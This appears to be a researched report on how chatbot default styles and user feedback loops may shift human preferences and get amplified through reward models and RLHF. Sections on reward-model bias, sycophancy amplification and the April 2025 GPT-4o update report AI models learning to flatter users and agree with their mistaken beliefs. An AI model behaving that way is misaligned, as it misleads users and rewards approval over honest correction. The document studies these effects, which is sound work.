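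By this measure, 20% of the similar pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent. One PRISM rater saw "Hello" answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on three occasions and scored it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, one rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in different words.

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 cases in which a PRISM rater had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, meaning that the rater probably had no real preference, as with the greeting. They attributed another 14 to constructed preferences. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Of the remaining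 five, four appeared to be mistakes and one a real but unsettled opinion.

These proportions describe only the 44 cases, which the researchers selected because the ratings were inconsistent. They do not mean that more than half of all ratings are meaningless. The classification depends on guesses about what raters were thinking. Some differences might come from something else on the screen, such as a better or worse answer beside the one being scored.

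The PluriHarms figures come from very few requests. The researchers judged only three pairs equivalent, and up to 100 people rated them. For those pairs, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points, but that figure could change a lot if one pair was less equivalent than it seemed.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters' inconsistency is not random. Random inconsistency would largely average out when many people rate the same thing, but the less consistent half of PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. For 18.6% of requests, removing the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether the request was harmful.

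This matters when deciding which raters to trust, but it does not show that the consistent raters were right. The scale stops at 100, so a person who scores nearly everything above 90 has far less room to be inconsistent than someone who uses the middle of the scale. That alone could make consistent raters look stricter. The researchers also say that nobody yet knows whether filtering out inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

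None of this is evidence of preference drift, though a developer could easily mistake it for drift. Someone who scores an answer 54 in March and 87 in June might only have noticed a different aspect of it each time.

The inconsistency also suggests that exposure would influence raters most when they have no settled opinion to weigh against it. Someone forming an opinion on the spot may use whatever is available, including a predicted score, the previous answer or the chatbot's usual layout. Raters often have firm views about whether an answer is correct, but probably weaker ones about whether it should contain four bullet points or six.

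### Expert and general readers

Ratings also depend on who gives them. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers who had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts in creative writing to imitate 50 celebrated authors in passages of up to 450 words. GPT‑4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same from written instructions and examples. Then 28 of these writers and 516 college-educated members of the public compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, and chose the better one without being told which was which. The writers never judged their own work.

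The study's odds ratios imply that trained writers chose the AI passage as better written about 27% of the time, while general readers chose it about 57% of the time. A company that hired only general readers as raters would train its model towards prose that trained writers dislike, and nothing in its data would reveal the problem.

The trained writers did not object to AI authorship as such. The researchers also trained GPT‑4o on the complete works of individual authors, which removed many features typical of its writing, including clichés. Trained writers then chose the AI passage as better written 58% of the time, and general readers chose it 70% of the time. An AI detector flagged 97% of the earlier AI passages but only 3% of the new ones. Before this training, trained writers were less likely to prefer passages that the detector scored as more obviously AI-written, but the score made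 much less difference to general readers' choices.

General readers also barely agreed with one another. Their agreement on writing quality was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Their tastes may have varied, or many may have had no strong preference between the passages. Either way, a small shared liking for AI prose was enough to produce a clear majority.

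In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) combined five datasets in which 101 people had judged 1,471 human and AI stories, and trained a separate statistical model to predict each person's choices from features of the text. The readers fell into two groups. One group, mostly ordinary readers, gave more weight to readability and richness of language, while the other, mostly experts, cared more about how themes developed, the variety of rhetoric and the story's emotional arc. However, the experts and ordinary readers had mostly judged different stories, which may explain some of the difference.

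The pattern is less clear outside fiction. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters tended to prefer scientific passages revised by a language model, mainly because they found them clearer and more exciting, but they preferred the human original in a substantial share of cases. They disagreed about which versions seemed trustworthy and authentic, with some clearly favouring the human text and others the revision. Most raters also guessed which passage involved AI from clues such as uniform sentence lengths and bullet lists, so their feelings about AI could have affected their ratings.

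None of these studies compared people according to how much AI text they had read, so they are weak evidence that the public has got used to AI prose while experts have resisted it. Trained writers may dislike clichés because their teachers taught them to, and they may also prefer the style of people with the same training. General readers may have liked smooth, readable prose all along. The studies better support a different conclusion, that a developer's choice of raters affects the model's style.

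### How long do the changes last?

In the recommender and annotation experiments, people who saw different predictions or suggestions gave different ratings or labels to the same material, which is good evidence of anchoring. Neither set of experiments shows lasting drift. Adomavicius and colleagues say that researchers have rarely studied whether the effect persists, and propose measuring it again after delays of a day to a month.

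Criteria drift comes closer to a change in preference, because a person who revises a standard applies it to the next answer as well. But the EvalGen sessions lasted about an hour and the dietitians' and teachers' interviews an hour and a half, and many participants were asked to think about standards they had never needed to put into words. Someone who says during a session that they like bulleted lists may have discovered an old preference, formed a new one, or only described the output they were looking at.

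If seeing a style makes people rate it higher for even an hour, this could affect most of a regular chatbot user's ratings, because each session shows them the usual style again. The effect would disappear if they stopped using the product.

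## How does a shifted preference enter a reward model and grow?

A reward model learns from which answers people chose, but the data don't record why they chose them. If people become slightly more likely to pick a style because they see it every day, the reward model gives that style a slightly higher score. Reinforcement learning can then make the style much more common in the language model's output, even though the difference in score is small.

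### Why comparisons cannot separate quality from familiarity

Suppose raters compare answer A, written in a chatbot's default style, with answer B, written in another style. They might choose A because it is better, or because they are more used to answers like it. In the Bradley–Terry model the two reasons add up, as in the formula for typicality bias from Zhang and colleagues:

```
log-odds of choosing A = (quality of A − quality of B)
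                       + (familiarity of A − familiarity of B)
```

A reward model gives each answer a single score, so it can learn only the sum of the things that influence raters' choices, such as quality and familiarity. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the best-fitting scores reproduce the true choice probabilities. The scores are enough to predict choices but not to show why people made them. If raters choose A over B 55% of the time, the score gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. The gap would be the same if A were better by 0.20, equally good but more familiar by 0.20, or worse by 0.30 but more familiar by 0.50.

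As with typicality bias, more ratings from the same people would not help. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports a similar problem in simulated robot tasks. Ordinary reward models soon stopped improving as comparisons rose from 200 to 2,000, because the extra comparisons reinforced their reliance on irrelevant features. A method that also used people's reasons for their choices kept improving. Reasons would probably help less with familiarity, since someone who likes a layout because they see it daily may sincerely say they like it because it is clear.

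Comparing raters with different amounts of exposure could help separate the two terms. If newcomers choose A 50% of the time and regular users choose it 55% of the time, the 0.20 might come from regular users' exposure, or from their doing more work that suits lists. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) treats such differences between users as confounders, factors that distort an apparent cause-and-effect relationship. It argues that developers must adjust for them, but developers can adjust for exposure only if it was recorded.

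### How a 55% vote becomes an 88% habit

Take two equally good answers, and suppose exposure raises the share of raters choosing the default style from 50% to 55%. The reinforcement learning step, in which β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model, has an exact solution. For two styles it is

```
new odds of the default style = old odds × exp(score gap / β)
```

If the starting model uses each style half the time, the old odds are 1. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is exp(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4. The new odds are 7.4 to 1, so the model uses the default style in about 88% of its answers. A shift of 5 percentage points among raters has therefore moved the output by 38 points.

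The preference grows because dividing by β has the same effect as raising the raters' odds to the power 1/β. Their odds were 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22 to 1, and a β of 0.1 raises them to the tenth power. The table shows the result for other values of β, and for a case in which only half the raters were exposed, so 52.5% of all votes favor the default style.

| Penalty weight β | Output in the default style, all raters exposed | Output in the default style, half exposed |
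|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 73% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 88% |

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that the model reproduces the vote when β is 1 and the starting split is even. With no penalty, a vote of 51 to 49 is enough to make the model always give the majority's answer. The paper proposes a different penalty, which rewards varied output and makes the model give each answer in proportion to its votes. This would prevent the growth from 55% to 88%, but the model would still copy the 5 points that came from exposure.

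A default style rarely starts from an even split, because it is what the model already tends to produce. Suppose the starting model uses it 80% of the time and β is 0.1. If raters choose the default 55% of the time, its share rises to 97%, and the next round of training could start from there. If raters are indifferent, the share stays at 80%, so a default can survive without anyone preferring it. If raters choose the alternative 55% of the time, the default's share falls to 35%, so training can also remove a default that people mildly dislike.

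These figures depend on the strong assumptions that there are only two styles, that they are equally good, and that exposure has the same effect on every prompt. They also assume that the reward model learns the votes exactly and that training runs until it reaches the exact solution. In practice, developers often stop training earlier, which reduces the effect. β also means little without the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. The 88% figure therefore shows how strong the mechanism can be, but it is not a forecast for any particular chatbot.

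### Reward models that exaggerate features

Real reward models do not learn people's preferences exactly. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested them on five features common in chatbot writing: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. For each feature, GPT‑4o rewrote an answer to each of 100 questions to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Both versions were therefore rewrites, and ideally differed only in the feature. Three people judged each pair, as did four reward models trained on the same public preference dataset.

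On average, the features had a correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's, so the models favoured features that people, if anything, slightly disliked. The models scored the longer answer higher in 60% of pairs, while people preferred it in 34%. For the answer with more jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 21%. Across all five features, the models' choices differed from those of the majority of human judges on 39% of pairs.

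List formatting, the feature most like a chatbot's default layout, was different. The reward models chose the more structured answer almost 90% of the time, but people preferred it about as often, so on this test the models did not exaggerate the preference.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the biases in a sample of 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer contained a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time, close to the 55% in the example above. The researchers suggest that reward models learn such small imbalances as shortcuts and then rely on them too heavily. This is plausible, but the sample alone cannot prove it, because the answers with jargon may also have been better in other ways.

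The human judgements also don't show what people preferred before chatbots. For four of the features, the judges were online workers who had passed an assessment for AI-related tasks, so many had probably read a lot of chatbot text. For vagueness, the researchers judged the answers themselves.

### Repairing the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models with counterfactual data, which are examples altered to show what should happen if one feature changes. They found training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT‑4o add it to the rejected answer, while keeping the other answer marked as preferred. They used between 500 and 1,000 such pairs per feature to offset the many examples in which the preferred answer had the feature.

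After this extra training, the models' disagreement with human judges fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. On average, the gap between how often the models and people chose the answer with the feature fell from 20.5 to 10 percentage points. Most of the improvement was on jargon and vagueness. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user. With only 100 pairs per feature, either rise could be due to chance. But Bharadwaj and colleagues' explanation makes sense: the reward models had not originally favoured these features more than people did, so the new examples pushed the models too far against them. The added examples only show the feature losing, so they give the models no evidence of how much people reasonably like it.

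A developer could use counterfactual pairs to reduce the reward model's preference for lists to the human level, but exposure to the default may already have raised that level. In the earlier example, a reward model that matched people's preferences perfectly would still favour the default style by 55 to 45. To remove the extra 5 points, the developer would need to know how people would have chosen without the exposure.

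Corrections for length bias can also go too far. Early reward models tended to favour long answers, so developers began selecting training data to prevent this. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. An older model favoured wordy answers, while several newer ones sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

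### A preference for particular models' styles

A model's style is harder to measure than length. Fein and colleagues took 4,800 answers to real users' prompts and calculated how probable each one was under one language model compared with a panel of others. A high value means the answer reads more like that model's writing than like the others'. They did this for ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, then checked whether the same five reward models gave higher scores to answers in any of these styles.

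All five reward models were sensitive to style, though usually only slightly. The average strength of the correlation was about 0.1, which corresponds to roughly 1% of the variation in how the answers ranked. For some individual styles it reached 0.2 to 0.4, or 4 to 16% of the variation. Reward models penalised some styles and favoured others.

Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models may favour styles that were common in their training data. Such a bias could strengthen a house style even if no rater's taste had changed, as could AI judges' preference for their own text. The study does not establish this explanation because it did not match the answers for quality. A reward model might score one style higher because the model that writes that way gives better answers.

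*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that training after the initial text-prediction stage makes a model's writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable writing when it judges answers. This is evidence against the simplest version of this loop, in which a model trained towards a style comes to prefer that style as a judge and then trains its successor further in the same direction.

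### When training makes a behaviour more common

Even a biased reward model does not strengthen every feature that people like. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when it will. They were interested in sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief, but the result holds for any feature that an answer either has or lacks, such as a bulleted list. For a given prompt, and assuming that training reaches the exact solution, the feature becomes more common if and only if

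```
average of exp(score / β) over answers with the feature
    is greater than
average of exp(score / β) over answers without it
```

Both averages are over answers from the starting model. When β is large, training changes the model only a little, and the condition is roughly that answers with the feature score higher on average. When β is small, the highest scores dominate the averages. A few bulleted answers with exceptionally high scores could then make bullets more common, even if the typical bulleted answer scored below the typical plain one.

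Shapira and colleagues also traced the condition back to the raters. If the reward model fits their choices exactly and training is light, the feature spreads when the average log-odds of choosing an answer with it over one without it are positive. Winning most comparisons is not enough. Suppose raters choose the bulleted answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, where the plain answer is outstanding. The average is

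```
(9 × 0.20 − 2.94) / 10 ≈ −0.11
```

so light training would make bullets rarer. If exposure then added 0.20 to the log-odds in every pair, the average would rise to about 0.09 and bullets would spread instead. A small shift in taste can therefore reverse the direction of training when the original preference was close to balanced.

To measure how often public reward models favour sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief, such as a tentative wrong answer, to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions.

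They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers made the selected answer more likely to be sycophantic on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and less likely on the others. The condition therefore predicted the direction of change, but this was a fairly easy test because the same kind of score was used to group the questions and to pick the answers. A model that had gone through RLHF was also more sycophantic overall than its starting model.

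Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, since that person may share the mistake. They have not tested this. If they are right, thumbs-up clicks from ordinary users carry more of the bias than comparisons by hired raters, because those users have usually asked the question themselves.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI used such clicks in its April 2025 update to GPT‑4o, which made the model flatter its users. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had meant to improve the model's default personality but focused too much on short-term feedback. The clicks were one of several changes in the update, and others involved memory and more recent data. OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy.

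Adding a reward signal can reverse a model's behaviour even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 below a candid one, while a signal based on clicks scores it 0.5 higher. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the flattering answer scores 0.22 lower overall. With equal weights, it scores 0.10 higher. Starting from an even split with β at 0.1, the share of flattering answers would be about 10% in the first case and 73% in the second. These numbers are invented for illustration because OpenAI has not published its weights.

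The update is evidence that user feedback can change a deployed model, but not that an earlier default had changed what users liked. OpenAI did not report whether long-standing users rewarded flattery more than new users did. Such a difference would be a first sign of preference drift, though the two groups could differ in other ways.

In the small user trial before the release, OpenAI relied on the same kind of feedback, looking at users' clicks, their choices between answers and how much they used the model. Most of the automated tests also gave good results, but none specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the trial. Such a trial would be just as unlikely to catch a preference created by a default, because its users would have had much the same exposure to that default as the users whose clicks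 trained the model.

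## What happens when the loop runs for many rounds?

Over many rounds of training and feedback, a shift of a few percentage points could fade or grow until one style replaces the others. Nobody has followed real users and a real chatbot for that long, so the evidence comes from mathematical models and experiments with simulated users.

### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining on the latest records, and the paper analyzes what happens when they retrain repeatedly.

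It may lead to a stable point, a model that is the best fit to the data that appear after its own release. Retraining then returns the same model. But a different model might have a lower error once released, because it would produce different data. A simplified version of one of the paper's examples shows how. Suppose a model predicts the chance that a coin lands heads, and the coin responds to the prediction:

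```
chance of heads = 0.6 + 0.2 × prediction
```

If the model first predicts 0.5, the coin lands heads 70% of the time. Retraining raises the prediction to 0.70, then 0.74, and the prediction settles at 0.75, where it matches how often the coin lands heads. The average squared error there is 0.188. A prediction of 0.83 has a lower error, 0.183, even though the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. The higher prediction pushes the coin further towards heads, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

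By the same logic, a developer could predict users' choices better by making their tastes more uniform. A stable model would fit the tastes it had helped to create. Neither the better predictions nor the close fit would show what people would have liked without the model.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a single stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the error measure has a suitable shape. Under similar conditions, the stable point is also close to the best possible model. Without such conditions, retraining may never settle. For example, if the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than a half and 0 whenever it predicts more, the model's prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining settles on the worst model available.

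In this basic framework, the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first one released, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. A framework for preference drift has to account for earlier models, because people bring the tastes they formed with one chatbot to the next.

### A loop in which preferences move

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, built such a model. Each round has three steps. First, the model produces K outputs and a user picks one:

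```
chance of picking x = exp(τ × liking for x) / sum of exp(τ × liking) over the K outputs
```

Liking is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how well an output's features match the user's current preferences. The sharpness τ determines how much small differences in liking matter. With K = 2, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

The next model then learns to imitate the picks, possibly mixed with reference data, which come from outside the loop:

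```
new share of x = (1 − η) × share of x in the reference data
                 + η × share of x among the picks
```

Here η is the fraction of training data that comes from users' picks. When η is 1, there is no reference data.

Finally, users' preferences move towards what the new model produces:

```
new preferences = (1 − β) × old preferences + β × average features of the new outputs
```

Here β is how fast preferences change, and it is unrelated to the training penalty of the same name. If β is 0, preferences never change. If β is 0.2, they move a fifth of the way towards the model's average output each round.

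### Two styles, twenty rounds

In this example, a model writes 60% of its answers in a default style and 40% in an alternative. Users are indifferent, so each style has a preference weight of 0.50. They choose between two answers at a time, with τ = 1, β = 0.2 and no reference data.

In the first round, users pick at random, so 60% of their picks are in the default style and the next model uses it 60% of the time. The weight on the default then rises from 0.50 to 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.52, leaving 0.48 on the alternative. In the second round, 36% of pairs contain two default answers and 48% contain one of each style. Users now choose the default in 51% of the mixed pairs, so its share rises to 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.51, or about 0.605.

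| Round | Default's share | Preference weights (default, alternative) | Default's share if β = 0 | Default's share if half the data is an even reference mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 0.50, 0.50 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 60% | 0.52, 0.48 | 60% | 55% |
| 2 | 60.5% | 0.54, 0.46 | 60% | 52.6% |
| 3 | 61.4% | 0.55, 0.45 | 60% | 51.5% |
| 10 | 76% | 0.68, 0.32 | 60% | 50.2% |
| 20 | 99% | 0.92, 0.08 | 60% | 50.0% |

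A developer who checked after three rounds would find that the default's share had risen by 1.4 percentage points, which could be mistaken for noise. The change is much slower with a smaller β. At β = 0.01, the default's share is only 61% after ten rounds.

The default can take over even if users initially prefer the alternative. Suppose they begin by choosing the alternative in 52.5% of mixed pairs, and everything else stays the same. The default's share first falls to about 58%, but users still see it more often than the alternative. After three rounds they slightly prefer the default, and it eventually takes over. If their preferences had stayed fixed, the alternative would have taken over instead. In the final records, users overwhelmingly choose the default, with no sign that they once preferred the alternative.

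### When one output takes over

Without reference data, a mixture of outputs can persist only if users like all of them equally. Otherwise the better-liked outputs gain share in every round. Wei and colleagues show that the loop can end at any single output, with the model producing only that output and users' preferences matching it exactly.

They also prove that the loop moves towards such an end point once it is close enough, but the theorem is narrower than the paper's summary suggests. In the two-style example, it applies only if the default already makes up more than 95% of the output and users strongly prefer it. It therefore doesn't cover a default that starts at 60% of the output with indifferent users, although the calculation reaches the same end point in that case.

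Outputs with identical features do not displace one another, because users have no reason to prefer one. For example, if users care about bullets but not about word choice, the loop could eliminate plain paragraphs while leaving the wording varied.

### How much reference data is enough?

Reference data add the same mixture in every round, whatever users currently prefer. Wei and colleagues prove that enough of it leaves the loop with a single end point, which it reaches from any start. Their condition is

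```
η × (L_p + 2 × L_w) < 1

L_p = 2 × e^(2τ) × (2 + e^(2τ))
L_w = 2 × τ × e^(4τ)
```

L_p limits how much a change in the model's output can alter the next model, and L_w does the same for a change in preferences. When the condition holds, any difference between two starting points shrinks each round.

With τ at 1, L_p is about 139 and L_w about 109, so the condition requires η to be below 0.3%, which means more than 99.7% of the training data would have to come from outside the loop. These constants describe the worst case, and much less outside data can be enough. Solving the two-style example directly shows that the even split is the only end point when at least 20% of the data comes from the even reference mix. With 10%, there are two stable end points, and the default's share settles at about 87% if it starts ahead or 13% if it starts behind.

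The 20% figure is the same for any β above zero. Faster preference change makes the loop reach the same endpoint sooner. Sharper choices change the endpoint, and with τ at 5, the example needs about 56% reference data.

### Choosing the reference data

Some reference data cost more to collect than others. Wei and colleagues' method finds a low-cost mixture that keeps each kind of output the developer wants to protect above a chosen minimum, even in the worst case, where users' picks contain as little of the protected kinds as possible. For each value of η, the method uses linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, to find the cheapest reference mixture that meets the minimums. The developer then chooses the η with the lowest cost.

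Wei and colleagues tested the method on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. They wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks to each stay above 8% of the output, and they assigned these classes high collection costs.

| Reference data | Training data from picks | Cost per round | Smallest protected class after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix of all ten classes | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9% |
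| Even mix of all ten classes | 20% | 65,600 | 9.7% |
| Chosen by the method | 67% | 44,043 | 8.4% |

The chosen mixture was about 24% each of frogs, horses, ships and trucks, with a few cars. Since a third of the training data came from this mixture, each protected class was guaranteed about 8% of the data, even if users never picked that class. This minimum doesn't depend on the convergence theorem, but it requires the model to reproduce its training data accurately.

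The method did not meet that requirement with text. The team applied it to GPT‑2, a small language model from 2019, trained on news stories in four categories. They wanted world news to stay above 15%. GPT‑2 had been producing far less world news than its training data contained, so they raised the target they gave the method. World news still reached only 14%, and the chosen data cost more than an even mix.

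### Experiments with simulated users

Wei and colleagues also ran the loop on the same image generator without reference data. They simulated users with a classifier that identified what each picture showed and a formula that scored the pictures against the current preferences. When the simulated users began by preferring only airplanes, airplanes rose from about 10% of the output to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they began by preferring cats, cats came to dominate the output. With 90% real pictures in the training data, the ten classes of picture kept nearly equal shares of the output, whichever preference the users started with.

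The text experiment gave a similar result. Simulated readers who began by preferring sports pushed the share of sports stories in GPT‑2's output above 90% within ten rounds.

These experiments test selection much more than preference drift. The simulated users already strongly preferred one class, so it would have become more common even if their tastes had never changed. β was only 0.01, and after 20 rounds about 82% of the weight in the preference formula was still on the original preference. Raising β to 0.3 slowed the class's growth, because the simulated users first drifted towards the model's varied output. A better test of drift would start with indifferent users and a model whose output is uneven, as in the two-style example.

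Real training also departed from the equations. For a second image generator, the equations imply that airplanes would reach about 94% after one round, but they reached only about 59% after ten. Wei and colleagues attribute the slower change to declining picture quality, which made the classifier less certain about what the pictures showed. Their theorem doesn't cover these runs either, because with τ at 5, as in the experiments, it requires a share of picks below about one in ten billion.

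### Loops with fixed preferences

A loop can narrow a model's output even if nobody's taste changes. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues studied this simpler case in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024). Their example is the image generator Midjourney, which shows four pictures for each request. Users enlarge the one they like, and the public dataset JourneyDB contains only the enlarged pictures. A model trained on that dataset learns from users' choices without a reward model.

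If each model learns only from the outputs people pick, its outputs become better liked on average each round, until only the best-liked ones remain. The improvement is larger when the outputs vary more in how much people like them, so it slows as that variation shrinks.

Ferbach and colleagues also found that when users choose from a very large number of outputs, t rounds of retraining have the same effect as one round of RLHF with a penalty weight of 1/t. Ten rounds therefore correspond to a penalty weight of 0.1, which turned a 55% preference into an 88% share in the earlier example. The narrowing is slower when users see fewer candidates. With only two outputs to choose from, ten rounds would raise the share from 50% to about 73%.

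The loop can also affect features that nobody meant to select. In one experiment, Ferbach and colleagues favoured pictures that a classifier could identify confidently, regardless of what they showed. The ten classes' shares of the pictures became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Similarly, if clear answers happened to contain bullet points more often, chatbot users who consistently chose clear answers could increase the use of bullet points.

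Mixing in real pictures kept the classes roughly even, and the favoured quality still improved before levelling off. Reference data therefore doesn't have to stop a model from learning what people like.

The two theories differ mainly in which output comes to dominate. If preferences are fixed, it is the best-liked output, but if preferences move, an output can dominate because it was common at the start.

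### When several models learn from one another

Companies also train models on text that other companies' models wrote. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) extends the fixed-preference theory to several models that learn from one another's outputs. More selection by users always brings a single model's output closer to their preferences, but with several models the benefit can shrink or reverse. Selection changes one model, that model's outputs change the others, and the first model then trains on their outputs.

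This result is about how well models match preferences that stay fixed, so it doesn't tell us whether having several chatbots would make drift stronger or weaker. People who use chatbots with different styles see more varied outputs, which should weaken the pull towards any one style. But if the companies train on one another's outputs, those styles could become more alike.

### A loop built on trust

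Qiu and colleagues modelled a different kind of loop, in which people and a chatbot learn beliefs from each other. One AI system and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. Everyone makes their own noisy measurements. The AI system combines people's beliefs with its own and gives people the result, which they combine with what they already think.

People double count their own input because they treat the AI system's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it earlier. Each repetition makes everyone more confident without adding any information.

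The strength of the loop depends on λ₁, the weight the AI system gives each person's belief, and λ₂, the weight people give the AI system's belief compared with their own. The threshold is

```
(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ = 1
```

Suppose there are 100 people and both weights are 0.1. If each person reports one unit of confidence, the AI system gains 100 × 0.1 = 10 units and passes 10 × 0.1 = 1 unit back to each of them. This is the threshold, where each round returns as much confidence as people put in. Below it, the repeated confidence fades and new measurements lead everyone to the truth, but above it, the repeated confidence grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates at a steady rate, so early errors become permanent.

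In 15 simulated runs with the product at 1.1, the group always became certain of a wrong value. At 0.9, the runs moved towards the truth. The theorem shows that the group will not reach the exact value, but not how large the error will be. The error could be small if the early measurements were good.

Qiu and colleagues call the condition for lock-in relatively weak, since with 100 people both weights need only exceed 0.1. Whether it is weak depends on how the AI system weighs individuals as their number grows. If it averages their beliefs, each person's weight is 1/(N − 1) and the product equals λ₂, so lock-in requires people to trust the AI system more than themselves, whatever the group's size. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight in larger groups. They also note that fact-checking, and AI abilities that don't come from human opinions, could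 counteract the loop.

The team also simulated the loop with 100 agents run by GPT‑4.1 Nano, a small language model. Each agent held an opinion taken from a Reddit debate and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised the agents' own views. In a debate about the Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the agents began in two opposing camps and had almost identical views after 200 rounds. The researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority, so the simulation shows how such a loop could work but doesn't measure how much real people would defer to a chatbot.

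The trust model also applies better to facts than to styles. There is no true number of bullet points, so more evidence would not necessarily lead users back to a correct answer. A developer could still double count evidence by treating each new set of ratings as fresh confirmation that users like the default.

### How fast do preferences really move?

The most important unknown in Wei and colleagues' model is β. They chose its value and tried several others, but nobody has measured it for real users. They cite the experiments on opinionated writing assistants, AI-edited essays and AI-assisted stories as support for the idea that preferences move, but those experiments measured opinions and writing, not which answers people liked later. Akbulut and colleagues did not measure later preferences in their five-day study either.

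β also depends on how often the developer retrains. If exposure closed 1% of the gap between users' tastes and the model's output each week, β would be about 0.10 for a developer that retrained every ten weeks and 0.41 for one that retrained once a year. New users would lower the average, because they arrive with tastes the model has not yet influenced.

Users' preferences may also stop moving before they match the model's mixture of styles. If even endless exposure moved users only halfway from indifference to that mixture, the two-style example would need 11% reference data instead of 20% to return to an even split. Effects faded in several of the writing and persuasion experiments, which makes partial movement plausible but doesn't show how far preferences would move.

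Over many rounds, users' preferences may move apart instead of towards the average output. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) uses a rule from research on political polarisation, in which seeing something strengthens a person's existing like or dislike of it. Under this rule, a single default would divide users into two opposed groups. The average rating across both groups might barely change, even as individual tastes became extreme.

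Under this rule, preferences can change quickly. In one version, people become less impressionable with each exposure, yet someone whose liking for an item starts at 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1 still reaches about 0.7 after nine exposures. That speed is also an assumption. Dean and Morgenstern point out that people also get bored with very similar recommendations, which would work against a default as it became more common. The decline of "delve" after 2024 might be an example.

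All these loops also leave out deliberate changes by the developer, such as when OpenAI shortened ChatGPT's answers in August 2026. Developers train on large amounts of older human writing, which acts as reference data if it affects the style in question. But it may have little influence on a chatbot's layout, because few people laid out their writing that way before chatbots existed.

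## When is a changed preference a corrupted one?

In the loop models, users' preferences move towards the model's output, and the equations are the same whether users have discovered something they like or merely got used to it. A developer who wants to correct for the change has to know which of these happened. They could compare the new preference with the one the user would have had without any default, but that preference may not exist if people partly construct preferences while answering and every interface shows them something first.

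### The argument that no default is neutral

In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, Sunstein and Thaler (2003) imagine a cafeteria whose director notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. Something has to come first, so the director has to choose an order. The food could be arranged at random, to benefit customers, to make them as fat as possible, or to match what they would choose on their own. If the order determines what people take, there is no fact about what they would choose on their own, so the director cannot follow the last option, even though it sounds the most respectful.

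Requiring everyone to choose also influences what they choose, so it does not solve the problem. When employers required employees to decide whether to join the pension plan, more joined than under an opt-in rule, but fewer than under automatic enrolment. Some people would also rather not choose. A chatbot that asked for a preferred length before every answer would annoy many users.

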